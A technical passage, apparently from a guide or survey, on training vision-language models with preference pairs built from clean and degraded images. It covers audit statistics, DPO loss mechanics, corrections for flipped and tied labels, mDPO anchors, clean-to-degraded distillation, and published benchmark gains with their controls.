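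Suppose the reviewer prefers the clean-input answer in 77 pairs and the degraded-input answer in 9, and marks 114 ties. These invented numbers are close to the proportions in HiTab. With $a$ pairs for the clean input, $b$ for the degraded input and $n$ in total, the net advantage is

$$\Delta = \frac{a-b}{n} = \frac{77-9}{200} = 0.34$$

or 34 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{a+b}{n} - \Delta^2\right)} = \sqrt{\frac{0.43 - 0.1156}{200}} \approx 0.040$$

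The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 26 to 42 points, so even the low end is a clear advantage for the clean input.

Lin and colleagues checked 20 examples by hand, without knowing which version of their model had produced each output. They judged the later version's reasoning better in 55% of cases and the earlier version's better in 10%. The same formula gives a net advantage of 45 points, with an interval from about 16 to 74, so the sample is large enough to show which version is better but too small to show by how much.

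The result also depends on whether the program drops pairs with identical answers. If 80 of the 114 tied pairs had identical answers and the program had dropped them, the same 77 wins and 9 losses would come from 120 pairs, and the net advantage would rise to 57 points. The data would be no better, so audits are comparable only if they treat identical answers the same way.

An average can also hide a weak group. Half of the 200 questions might concern tables and have a net advantage of 60 points, while the other half concern simple diagrams and have a net advantage of 8. The average is still 34, but the diagram pairs contribute little and might be better left out.

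### When to stop the run

Developers should set the stopping rule before they see the results. At a minimum, they should not train if the 95% interval includes zero. Here are three possible audits of 200 pairs:

| Clean-input answer better | Degraded-input answer better | Tied | Net advantage (points) | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 9 | 114 | 34 | 26 to 42 | Continue to the next check |
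| 40 | 20 | 140 | 10 | 3 to 17 | Audit more pairs first |
| 30 | 22 | 148 | 4 | −3 to 11 | Stop |

Some training losses tolerate a share of wrong pairs, but none can recover a preference if wrong pairs are as common as right ones.

A good net advantage isn't enough, because the model may learn something else from the same pairs. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), a paper on models that read microscope slides of tissue, points out that DPO scores both answers with the same image. If one answer is more likely from the question alone, the loss can fall without the model reading the slide.

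Developers can check for this by testing how often simple rules that ignore the image, such as "pick the shorter answer" or "pick the one without a list", find the chosen answer in the 200 pairs. In the first audit above, always picking the better answer and tossing a coin for ties would find the chosen one in about 134 pairs, or 67%. If picking the shorter answer finds it in 75%, length predicts the chosen answer better than quality does, and developers should stop the run until they have balanced the lengths.

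It should also stop if the reviewer's notes show that most of the 77 wins come from refusals or broken formatting in the rejected answers, since such pairs contain little information about how to read images.

After a failed audit, developers can change the questions, the degradation or the filter, and build new pairs. They then need to audit a fresh random sample, because they chose the changes to fix problems found in the old one.

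## Training on the pairs

Training is quick once the pairs have passed the audit. Zhu and colleagues trained their 7B model in about 40 minutes on eight GPUs. What the model learns depends on details of the loss, including which image accompanies the rejected answer.

### The image that goes with the rejected answer

In SeVa and VisualDeltas, the loss uses the probabilities of both answers given the clean image. Huang and colleagues give consistency as the reason. Users will send clean images, so training should change how the model responds to them. The rejected answer is then an example of what not to say about a legible table.

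If the loss instead scored each answer against the image that produced it, the model could reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less probable given the degraded image. Suppose training doesn't change the model's behavior on clean images, but lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer given the small table by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (0 + 5) = 0.5$, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474. The model could achieve this by learning to recognize shrunken images and avoid its usual answers to them. It would read full-size tables no better than before, and the loss wouldn't train it toward any particular answer about small ones.

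The derivation of DPO also fails, because the term $Z(x)$ cancels only when both answers have the same prompt. The clean and degraded images make two different prompts, so the reward difference keeps an extra $\beta[\log Z(x_{\text{clean}}) - \log Z(x_{\text{degraded}})]$. Developers can train without this term, but the loss then no longer follows from the Bradley-Terry model.

*MCM-DPO* does include such a mixed comparison as one of the seven terms in its loss, with a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for the ordinary comparison on the clean image. The model therefore can't minimize the whole loss by changing only how it responds to degraded images.

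The general rule is to score both answers against the kind of input the finished model will receive. This is usually the clean input, but it is the degraded input when developers turn long texts into page images to save computation.

Training on clean images also changes the model's accuracy on degraded ones. After label-free training on HiTab pairs, Huang and colleagues' 7B model answered 47.95% of WikiTQ's questions correctly with images at 10% size, up from 40.00%. With full-size images, it improved by less than one percentage point. On MathVision with images at 10% size, its accuracy fell from 23.95% to 22.37%.

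### Learning rate, passes and LoRA rank

SeVa's settings from 2024 are a useful historical example. Zhu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, one pass through the data (an epoch) and 128 pairs per update. Two other methods from the same year made quite different choices:

| | SeVa | STIC | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 8,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 | 3 |
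| Pairs per update | 128 | 4 | 32 |
| Updates | about 60 | 1,500 | about 940 |
| Learning rate | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| LoRA rank | 1,024 | 128 | 64 |

The learning rates differ by a factor of 100, but how far training can move a weight also depends on the number of updates. With Adam-type optimizers, which are standard for language models, one update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates therefore gives a crude limit on the total movement. The limits for SeVa and STIC are close, at about 0.00012 and 0.00015, while the limit for mDPO is more than 60 times higher.

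LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, saves memory by freezing each weight matrix $W$ and training a correction made of two thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $d$. The number $r$ is the rank, and $a$ sets the scale of the correction. All three methods set $a$ to twice the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in 7B models, rank 64 trains 3% as many numbers as the matrix contains. SeVa's rank of 1,024 trains half as many numbers as the matrix contains, so its low-rank training is close to training the whole matrix.

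Zhu and colleagues tried six ranks. The MM-Vet score rose from 32.8 at rank 64 to 37.2 at rank 1,024, then dropped to 33.5 at rank 2,048. The POPE score at rank 2,048 was 84.5, below the untrained model's 85.9. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting, because a correction with such a high rank can overwrite what the model had already learned. A lower learning rate might have prevented it.

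In *Self-Supervised Visual On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters at SeVa's learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$. They used 96 questions per update and 65 or 130 updates. Their method has no preference pairs and so no $\beta$, but the shared learning rate is a reasonable place to start. Developers should still try a few values on either side.

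### Two ways to reach the same loss

The DPO loss depends only on the margin

$$m = \beta\,[d_\theta(y_w) - d_\theta(y_l)]$$

where $d_\theta(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training. Suppose the chosen answer goes up by 2 and the rejected one goes down by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$.

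Now suppose the chosen answer goes down by 2 and the rejected one by 7. The margin is $0.1 \times (-2 + 7) = 0.5$, so the loss is again 0.474. The two models behave very differently, though. If the chosen answer began with a probability of 10% and the rejected one with 5%, the results are:

| | Before training | Chosen up 2, rejected down 3 | Chosen down 2, rejected down 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 10% | 73.9% | 1.4% |
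| Rejected answer | 5% | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| All other answers | 85% | 25.9% | 98.6% |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

In the last column, nearly all the probability has moved to answers outside the pair. These may be better or worse than the chosen answer, and the loss contains no information about them.

It seems odd that the chosen answer can fall, because each update pushes it up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. The reason is that both answers depend on the same weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning lists of how sensitive each one is to every weight. A small update then changes them in proportion to

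$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2$$

The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how much the two answers have in common. "66.6% and 9.9%" and "33.4% and 90.1%" share a format and several tokens, so anything that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. If $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 = 1$, $\lVert g_l\rVert^2 = 4$ and $g_w\cdot g_l = 1.5$, the chosen answer changes by −0.5 and the rejected one by −2.5, so the margin still grows. The margin never shrinks, because it changes by $\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which can't be negative.

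Clean-and-degraded pairs may be especially prone to this. The rejected answer came from a different image, so it is often improbable given the clean image, and improbable answers tend to have large gradients.

*mDPO* reports that training vision-language models with DPO often makes the chosen answer less likely, and warns that this can do harm because chosen answers are often good. The harm is less certain with label-free pairs. On HiTab, a third of the clean-input answers are wrong, and making those less likely does no harm.

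Where the lost probability goes also matters. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, cite earlier theoretical work showing that a single update that lowers an answer's probability moves that probability toward the alternatives the model already favors. They doubted that this describes a whole training run, so they split the DPO update into a push toward chosen answers and a push away from rejected ones. At each stage of training, they checked whether each part moved the model toward the answers it would eventually give.

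For new prompts similar to the training data, the push toward chosen answers accounted for most of the effect. For prompts from a different dataset, it had the larger effect at first, but later the push away from rejected answers did, and the push toward chosen answers counteracted it. Wang and colleagues used text-only models and fixed pairs written by other models. In the clean-and-degraded method, the model writes the chosen answers itself, so the rejected ones probably matter even more.

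Developers should record the log-probability changes of the chosen and rejected answers separately during training, because the loss and the margin don't show whether the chosen answer is becoming more or less likely.

### Supporting the chosen answer

STIC's loss includes an extra term that rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer. Deng and colleagues minimize

$$-\log\sigma(m) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x), \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

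The second part is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer, with a very small weight. This term does distinguish between the two cases. It lowers the loss by 2/1024, or about 0.002, when the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 2, and raises the loss by the same amount when the log-probability falls by 2.

STIC's term is weak at the start of training. DPO pushes the chosen answer up with a force of $\beta\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This force starts at 0.05 if $\beta$ is 0.1, and STIC's term adds 0.001, or about 2%. In the gradient example, the term would need to be about 26 times as strong to stop the chosen answer's probability from falling. Its relative influence grows later because its force stays constant while DPO's shrinks, but the two are equal only when the margin reaches about 4.6.

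Deng and colleagues tested STIC without the rejected answers by replacing the preference stage with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen descriptions. They kept the second stage, which uses labeled data. ScienceQA accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 68.9% for the untrained model and 75.3% for full STIC. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about images, the score was 76.7, below the untrained model's 77.3 and full STIC's 79.2. The rejected answers contributed, but this test doesn't show whether the extra term did.

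The method in *mDPO* has a stronger remedy, which it calls an anchor:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\, d_\theta(y_w) - \delta\big)$$

With the default $\delta = 0$, this term is 0.598 when the chosen answer has gone up by 2 and 0.798 when it has gone down by 2. This difference of 0.2 is about 50 times the difference STIC's term produces. At the start of training, the anchor doubles the push on the chosen answer, which would be enough to make it rise in the gradient example.

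The pairs in *mDPO* came from Silkie, a collection of ranked answers from 12 models, so the chosen answers were usually worth making more likely. In label-free training, an anchor raises the probability of every clean-input answer, including confident misreadings. A modest anchor makes sense when the probability of the chosen answers is falling and the audit found most of them correct. If many of them are wrong, the relative loss alone is safer.

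### Correcting for a known flip rate

On HiTab, 73 of the 680 rankable pairs (10.7%) are inverted. In research on noisy preferences, such pairs are said to have flipped labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that if a comparison is labeled in one direction with probability $q$, the ideal margin under ordinary DPO is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. An answer that should win 95% of the time should therefore have a margin of 2.94. If 10.7% of labels are flipped, it wins only 85.3% of the time, and the margin shrinks to 1.76. Flips weaken the learned preference but don't reverse it, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels.

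If developers know the flip rate $\varepsilon$, they can correct the loss so that it is right on average. Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary loss and $\tilde\ell(m)$ for the corrected one. Flipping a label swaps the two answers and turns $m$ into $-m$. The corrected loss should therefore satisfy two equations, one for each true direction:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(-m) = \ell(m)$$

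$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(-m) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(m) = \ell(-m)$$

Multiplying the first by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, removes $\tilde\ell(-m)$:

$$\tilde\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

The last step uses the fact that $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$. For HiTab's rankable pairs, $\varepsilon = 0.107$ and the fraction is 0.137, so

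$$\tilde\ell(m) = \ell(m) - 0.137\,m$$

At a margin of 0.5, the corrected loss is 0.406 for a correctly labeled pair. Flipping the label changes the margin to −0.5 and the corrected loss to 1.043. The average of the two losses, weighted by 89.3% and 10.7%, is 0.474, which equals the ordinary loss with perfect labels.

The correction makes training push harder on every pair, including the inverted ones. At the start, the slope of the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.637. The method relies on correctly labeled pairs outweighing similar pairs with wrong labels, so a large model that memorizes individual pairs will learn the wrong ones more firmly. The corrected loss also has no minimum, because the extra term keeps falling as the margin grows, so developers need to stop training early.

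A gentler option, cDPO, treats each label as only probably right. Its loss, $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$, is lowest at $m = \log(607/73) \approx 2.12$, and training reduces any margin larger than that. This doesn't remove the bias, but it limits how strongly the model can learn the preference in any one pair.

Both formulas assume that pairs are flipped at random, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. But pairs can also be flipped systematically. If a certain table layout makes the model misread the full-size image every time, all the pairs from that layout will be flipped, with no correct ones to offset them.

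### Why the correction fails on ties

The 10.7% excludes the 904 tied pairs, which make up 57% of the HiTab total. Neither response in a tied pair is more accurate than the other, but the corrected loss still pushes the pair's margin up, 27% harder than ordinary DPO does.

A tied pair needs a weaker training signal, but including the ties by counting half of them as flips makes the signal stronger. The flip rate becomes $(73 + 452)/1584$, or 33.1%, and the extra term grows from $0.137\,m$ to $0.983\,m$. The initial push is then about three times as strong as in ordinary DPO, because the formula compensates for noisy labels with a stronger signal and the ties now count as evidence of noise.

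No other choice of $\varepsilon$ will help, because no single function of the margin can be lowest at zero, as ties require, and also lower at a positive margin than at zero, as learning from informative pairs requires. The program therefore has to treat ties and informative pairs differently.

### Separate losses for flips and ties

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, do this by guessing during training whether each pair is clean (correctly labeled), flipped or tied. The only evidence is the margin itself:

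1. Compute the pair's margin under the current model.
2. Subtract a running average of recent margins and divide by their running standard deviation. Call the result $z$.
3. Turn $z$ into three weights that add up to 1. A high $z$ favors "clean", a low $z$ favors "flipped", and a $z$ near zero gives "tied" its largest share.
4. Use the weights to mix three losses.

| Guess | Loss | At margin 0.5 | At margin −0.5 | Effect |
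|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | 0.474 | 0.974 | Raises the margin |
| Flipped | $-\log\sigma(-m)$ | 0.974 | 0.474 | Lowers the margin |
| Tied | $\log(1+e^{\lvert m\rvert})$ | 0.974 | 0.974 | Moves the margin toward zero |

The losses for flips and ties are the same at positive margins. At negative margins, the flip loss keeps reversing the preference, while the tie loss brings the margin back toward zero. The margins all start at zero and carry no evidence, so training begins with ordinary DPO. The correction then comes in gradually, and more strongly for pairs where one guess clearly dominates.

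Cho and colleagues tested this on text-only models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A separate reward model compared the trained models' answers with those from ordinary DPO. Over 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons on average, and the next-best method won 55.5%. When they flipped 30% of the labels, a 1.5B model trained with PLC-DPO still won 61.9% of comparisons against ordinary DPO trained on unflipped data. That test used Vicuna, which has only 80 questions.

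In another test, up to 30% of the pairs were replaced with pairs of equally scored answers, and PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. So the method tolerates ties, although handling them separately may not be the main reason. Removing the loss for flips lowered the average win rate of the 1.5B model from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the loss for ties lowered it only to 57.6%.

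The weights are a poor guide to which pairs are tied. On a dataset with several human judgments per pair, the average weight for "tied" was 8% for pairs where people agreed on a winner and 10% for pairs that most people called a tie. If the three guesses start out equal, the formula can't give "tied" a weight above one third. The weight for "flipped" was 26.5% when Cho and colleagues had flipped only 5% of the labels. Subtracting the average margin may partly explain this high weight, because it makes a correct pair with a below-average margin look flipped.

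Clean-and-degraded pairs would be a hard case for this method. If both answers to a HiTab question are right but the chosen one is shorter, a model that has begun to prefer short answers will give the pair a large margin, and its label will count as clean. A table that the model always misreads causes a similar problem, because the model's preferences support the wrong label. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the model and its reference copy share systematic errors, and here the same model also wrote both answers. Dropping pairs with matching final answers before training is a simpler and probably more effective way to deal with many of the ties.

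Qu and colleagues use evidence other than the margin. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and train a small network to weight the pairs so that the model's preferences stay the same when the wording changes. This doesn't require correct answers either. But a preference for short answers also stays the same when prompts are reworded, so consistency alone can't show that a preference is right.

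### When the model ignores the image

Even with perfect labels, the model can learn the preferences without using the image. *mDPO* shows this with Bunny, a 3B vision-language model trained on 10,000 pairs. Its score on MMHalBench, a test of made-up details, was about the same with or without the images in training, and slightly higher without them. The loss allows this because the image is the same on both sides of the comparison.

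The remedy in *mDPO* is a second comparison that keeps the answer fixed and changes the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{clean}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_{\text{clean}})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{degraded}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_{\text{degraded}})}\right)$$

Suppose the model learns to prefer short answers and the chosen answer is short. The answer's log-probability might go up by 2 with both the clean image and the degraded one. The margin is then zero, and the loss stays at 0.693. To lower the loss, the model has to make the answer's probability depend on which image it is given.

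This comparison has the same weakness as scoring the rejected answer against the degraded image, because the model can lower the loss just by changing how it responds to degraded images. *mDPO* therefore adds the comparison, with equal weight, to the ordinary DPO loss and an anchor that discourages the model from lowering the answer's probability on the clean image.

| Model | Training | MMHalBench score (0 to 6) | Answers with made-up details on MMHalBench | Descriptions with absent objects on Object HalBench |
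|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| | DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| | mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% |
| | DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% |
| | mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% |

Ordinary DPO hardly helped on these tests and made LLaVA worse on one, while the full method improved every result. Bunny improved partly because it said less. On AMBER, another benchmark, it mentioned 67.4% of the real objects, down from 75.6%.

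*MCM-DPO* applies the same idea to writing alt text, where the model sees an image and the social media post it appears in. It keeps the human-written description and swaps either the image for an altered one or the post for a random one from elsewhere in the data. Each of these comparisons has a weight of 0.5, while the remaining four terms, which change two or three things at once, have a weight of 0.2.

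Both methods need labels, but the image comparison would be easy to add to clean-and-degraded training because the developers already have both images and the chosen answer. However, the comparison trains the model to give the chosen answer a lower probability when the image is degraded, even if that answer is still right. On HiTab, the model answered 456 questions correctly at both sizes, and the comparison would teach it to give those answers a lower probability on small tables. The comparison therefore suits questions that depend on detail the degradation removes.

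### Distillation from clean to degraded images

Li and colleagues drop the pairs altogether. In their method, called S²VOPD, a teacher sees the clean image and guides a student that sees a degraded copy. Teacher and student are nearly the same model, since the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Each update works as follows:

1. Shrink the image to between 30% and 60% of its width and height, and add noise to half of the shrunken copies.
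2. Have the student write eight answers from the degraded copy.
3. At every token of those answers, compute the teacher's probabilities for the next token given the clean image and the same preceding words.
4. Adjust the student so that its own probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

The loss averages the difference between the two sets of probabilities over the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}, y_{<t}),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{degraded}}, y_{<t})\big)$$

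$D$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the teacher and student agree. Suppose the student is writing "The percentage is 6". Both models probably agree on the first three words, so those words add almost nothing to the training signal. At the digit, the teacher might give "6" a probability of 90% and "8" 10%, while the student gives each 50%. The divergence there is about 0.10, so nearly all of the signal comes from that token. DPO, by contrast, would give the whole answer a single label.

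Ties cause much less trouble for the same reason. If the teacher and student agree throughout, the student has nothing to learn, and training doesn't reward irrelevant differences in length. But when the clean image misleads the teacher and the student was right, the student still learns the teacher's mistake.

Li and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3.5-4B with the same 6,000 training questions. The figures are average accuracies in percent:

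| Training | Extra information | Six tests of fine visual detail | Three tests of visual math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.7 | 69.5 |
| TTRL (rewards the majority answer) | None | 73.6 | 72.6 |
| OPSD | Teacher sees the correct answer | 75.8 | 65.0 |
| Vision-OPD | Teacher sees where to look | 76.6 | 71.2 |
| S²VOPD | None | 76.4 | 73.3 |

With 12,000 questions from another collection, S²VOPD reached 77.4% on the tests of visual detail. That matches Qwen3.5-397B, a model about 100 times larger, and beats GPT-5.4's 72.8%.

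Training helped only when the student received a degraded image. When teacher and student both received the clean image, accuracy was 70.5%, no better than without training. In separate runs with a shorter limit on answer length, the same control scored only 65.2%, against 70.6% for the untrained model. The training may have made answers longer, so that the limit cut more of them off. Freezing the teacher at its starting weights made little difference, and the student still reached 76.0%.

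That last result is higher than the frozen teacher's 70.7% on the original images, even though the student learned to imitate the teacher from worse ones. Training on shrunken images probably helps the student see small details in large images, which is what these six tests measure.

The kind of degradation mattered more than its strength. Shrinking gave 75.1% to 75.7% across three strengths, with the middle one best. Cropping gave 71.5% when mild and 67.4% when severe. Li and colleagues explain that a crop can remove what the question is about. The student then can only learn to guess what the teacher saw, rather than to see it better.

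Distillation is the better choice when users will send poor images, because the model trains on such images. It also suits long answers in which only a few words depend on the image, and data with many ties. But it requires generating more answers. Li and colleagues generated about 100,000 for 130 updates, all during training, while SeVa's developers needed 32,000 and could generate them in advance.

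Preference pairs are easier to inspect, since a reviewer can read 200 of them before training starts. Developers can also reuse the same file for several runs. Pairs also make more sense when the degraded image no longer contains the information needed to answer, as with a table whose digits have vanished. A student can't learn to read missing digits, but a wrong figure from an illegible table still works as a rejected answer. Li and colleagues didn't include clean-and-degraded pairs among their comparisons, so it is still unclear which method improves results more on the same model and questions.

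## Measured gains and the controls behind them

Published gains from clean-and-degraded pairs range from almost nothing to nearly 14 percentage points. They depend heavily on the base model and the test, and most trials lack a control to show how much of the gain comes from the degraded images.

### SeVa and STIC in 2024

Zhu and colleagues used SeVa to train LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, and tested it on nine benchmarks. The 7B version changed as follows:

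| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 30.5 | 37.2 | +6.7 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.4 | 72.2 | +8.8 |
| MMBench (English) | 64.3 | 65.6 | +1.3 |
| MMBench (Chinese) | 58.3 | 59.2 | +0.9 |
| POPE | 85.9 | 86.7 | +0.8 |
| SEED-Bench (images) | 65.7 | 65.8 | +0.1 |
| SHR (made-up details, lower is better) | 36.7 | 34.9 | −1.8 |
| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 67.5 | +0.7 |
| GQA | 62.0 | 60.7 | −1.3 |

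Most of the improvement is on MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench. Both are small benchmarks graded by GPT-4, and LLaVA-Bench, the smaller of the two, has 60 questions. All other scores changed by less than two points.

The loss on GQA is small but probably real, because GQA's usual test set has more than 12,000 questions. Zhu and colleagues suspect a trade-off between traditional question answering and the broader comprehension that newer benchmarks test. The 13B version's GQA score, however, went from 63.3 to 63.4, while its MM-Vet score rose by 5.6 points and its LLaVA-Bench score by 9.4.

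More training data raised the 7B model's MM-Vet score. When Zhu and colleagues drew questions from each of five collections in turn, the score ranged from 31.4 to 32.1 with 2,000 questions and from 34.1 to 35.9 with 16,000. Questions about everyday photos from GQA worked as well as questions about text in images from TextVQA, so the gain doesn't depend on training with questions about text.

They also tried further supervised fine-tuning on 102,000 text questions with their correct answers. This brought MMBench to 65.2 and POPE to 86.7, almost the same as SeVa, but MM-Vet only to 32.5. Of these three tests, SeVa has a clear advantage only on MM-Vet, which GPT-4 grades. The supervised run was also a weak baseline, because LLaVA-1.5 had already been trained on those answers.

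Deng and colleagues tested STIC on LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a model from early 2024. Its average score over seven benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 58.7, with the largest gain on ScienceQA (6.4 points) and the smallest on LLaVA-Bench (1.9). The older LLaVA-v1.5 gained only about two points on average.

Corrupted images can explain only part of STIC's 4.0-point gain. About half of the rejected descriptions came from misleading prompts. After the preference stage, Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with correct answers, adding the model's own description of the image to each prompt. In the final tests, the model described each image before answering. Without that step the average score was 57.6, so describing the image accounts for 1.1 points of the gain.

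The labeled stage probably accounts for more of the TextVQA gain than the rejected descriptions do. In a control run that kept the labeled stage but left out the rejected descriptions, the score rose from 60.3 to 63.7. With full STIC, it reached 65.2. The rejected descriptions added 1.5 of the 4.9 points, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that came from corrupted images and how much from misleading prompts.

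### VisualDeltas on tables and photos

Huang and colleagues trained both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on questions from HiTab, VQA or GQA, and tested each trained model on five datasets. The table shows how label-free training with images at 10% size changed accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Training questions | HiTab | WikiTQ | VQA | GQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | HiTab | +3.98 | +0.75 | +2.65 | +2.10 | +0.29 |
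| 7B | VQA | +0.88 | −1.00 | +4.80 | +4.65 | +0.79 |
| 7B | GQA | +2.27 | +1.80 | +3.90 | +3.40 | +0.36 |
| 3B | HiTab | +2.66 | +13.70 | +5.25 | +4.35 | +1.02 |
| 3B | VQA | +1.27 | +13.75 | +4.40 | +5.15 | −0.36 |
| 3B | GQA | +1.27 | +13.70 | +2.85 | +4.95 | −0.72 |

Accuracy rose in 27 of the 30 cases. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, both models gained about 4 points on average. On the other datasets, the 7B model gained 1.6 points and the 3B model gained 5.1, but the 3B model's gain drops to 2.2 if WikiTQ is excluded.

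The 3B model's gain on WikiTQ barely changed with the degradation strength or among the three sets of training questions, even though two of the sets are about photos. Supervised fine-tuning also raised the score, by 7 to 10 points. Before training, the 3B model answered 59% of HiTab's questions correctly but only 38% of WikiTQ's, while the 7B model did about equally well on both. The untrained 3B model may therefore have often given its WikiTQ answers in a form that the grading program rejected.

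The next table compares label-free training of the 7B model with the two methods that use the correct answers: supervised fine-tuning on correct clean-input answers, and label-based training on informative pairs. Huang and colleagues tested each model on full-size images and on images at 10% size. All figures are accuracy in percent:

| Training questions | Method | HiTab, full size | HiTab, 10% | WikiTQ, full size | WikiTQ, 10% | GQA, full size | GQA, 10% |
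|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 67.93 | 33.46 | 66.40 | 40.00 | 39.95 | 33.40 |
| HiTab | Supervised | 69.89 | 34.34 | 65.90 | 45.35 | 39.05 | 32.30 |
| HiTab | Label-free | 71.91 | 36.43 | 67.15 | 47.95 | 42.05 | 36.80 |
| HiTab | Label-based | 71.40 | 37.44 | 69.90 | 50.95 | 42.90 | 36.65 |
| VQA | Supervised | 65.40 | 29.42 | 62.85 | 43.30 | 42.10 | 34.35 |
| VQA | Label-free | 68.81 | 34.22 | 65.40 | 45.70 | 44.60 | 38.70 |
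| VQA | Label-based | 70.58 | 34.09 | 68.15 | 47.55 | 44.75 | 39.35 |
| GQA | Supervised | 64.27 | 31.88 | 66.05 | 45.40 | 43.05 | 36.20 |
| GQA | Label-free | 70.20 | 34.34 | 68.20 | 48.20 | 43.35 | 36.80 |
| GQA | Label-based | 69.19 | 34.72 | 69.60 | 48.20 | 47.50 | 41.15 |

Label-free training beat supervised fine-tuning in all 18 comparisons. On full-size images, label-based training scored an average of 1.4 points higher than label-free training. After training on VQA questions, the 3B model scored 37.15% on GQA with supervised fine-tuning, about 41.4% with label-free pairs and 42.50% with label-based pairs.

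The supervised runs are a poor baseline because they made the model worse on most datasets it hadn't trained on. Supervised training on VQA questions raised the 7B model's VQA accuracy to 65.20%, slightly above the 64.80% from label-free training, but lowered its MathVision accuracy from 24.87% to 18.36%. Gentler supervised training might have avoided these losses.

### Results on degraded test images

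After label-free training, the 7B model's accuracy on WikiTQ rose by 5.7 to 8.2 points with images at 10% size, compared with a change of −1.0 to +1.8 points at full size. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model has become robust to poor images. The HiTab results don't fit that conclusion well, because HiTab's tables are also very hard to read at 10% size, but accuracy on them rose by only 0.8 to 3.0 points, less than at full size.

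The untrained model may often ramble or give up when it can't read a table. Training makes such answers less likely, and a definite guess is sometimes right. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no degraded images, also raised accuracy on the small WikiTQ tables by 3.3 to 5.4 points. Counting the responses without a definite answer before and after training would test this explanation.

Label-free training helped more consistently on photos reduced to 10% size, with gains of 2.0 to 5.7 points on VQA and 3.4 to 5.3 on GQA. Many photos are still recognizable at that size, so the model may have learned to use poor images better. On MathVision, two of the three label-free models did slightly worse than the untrained one.

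### Right and wrong answers from clean images

Training on right-over-wrong pairs might help even if both answers came from clean images. To check this, Huang and colleagues had the model answer each question several times from the full-size image and paired a right answer with a wrong one. They compared these clean-only pairs with the label-based quality pairs, in which the wrong answer comes from the small image. The table gives the gains in accuracy, summed over the benchmarks:

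| Training questions | 7B, clean-only pairs | 7B, quality pairs | 3B, clean-only pairs | 3B, quality pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTab | 10.21 | 10.23 | 9.42 | 10.10 |
| VQA | 8.34 | 10.39 | 8.50 | 9.85 |
| GQA | 9.12 | 12.84 | 8.91 | 10.95 |

Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the degraded images add something beyond correctness. The advantage is at most 3.72 points in total, or less than one point per benchmark. It is 0.02 points for the 7B model trained on HiTab. The clean-only pairs produced at least 71% of the gain in every row.

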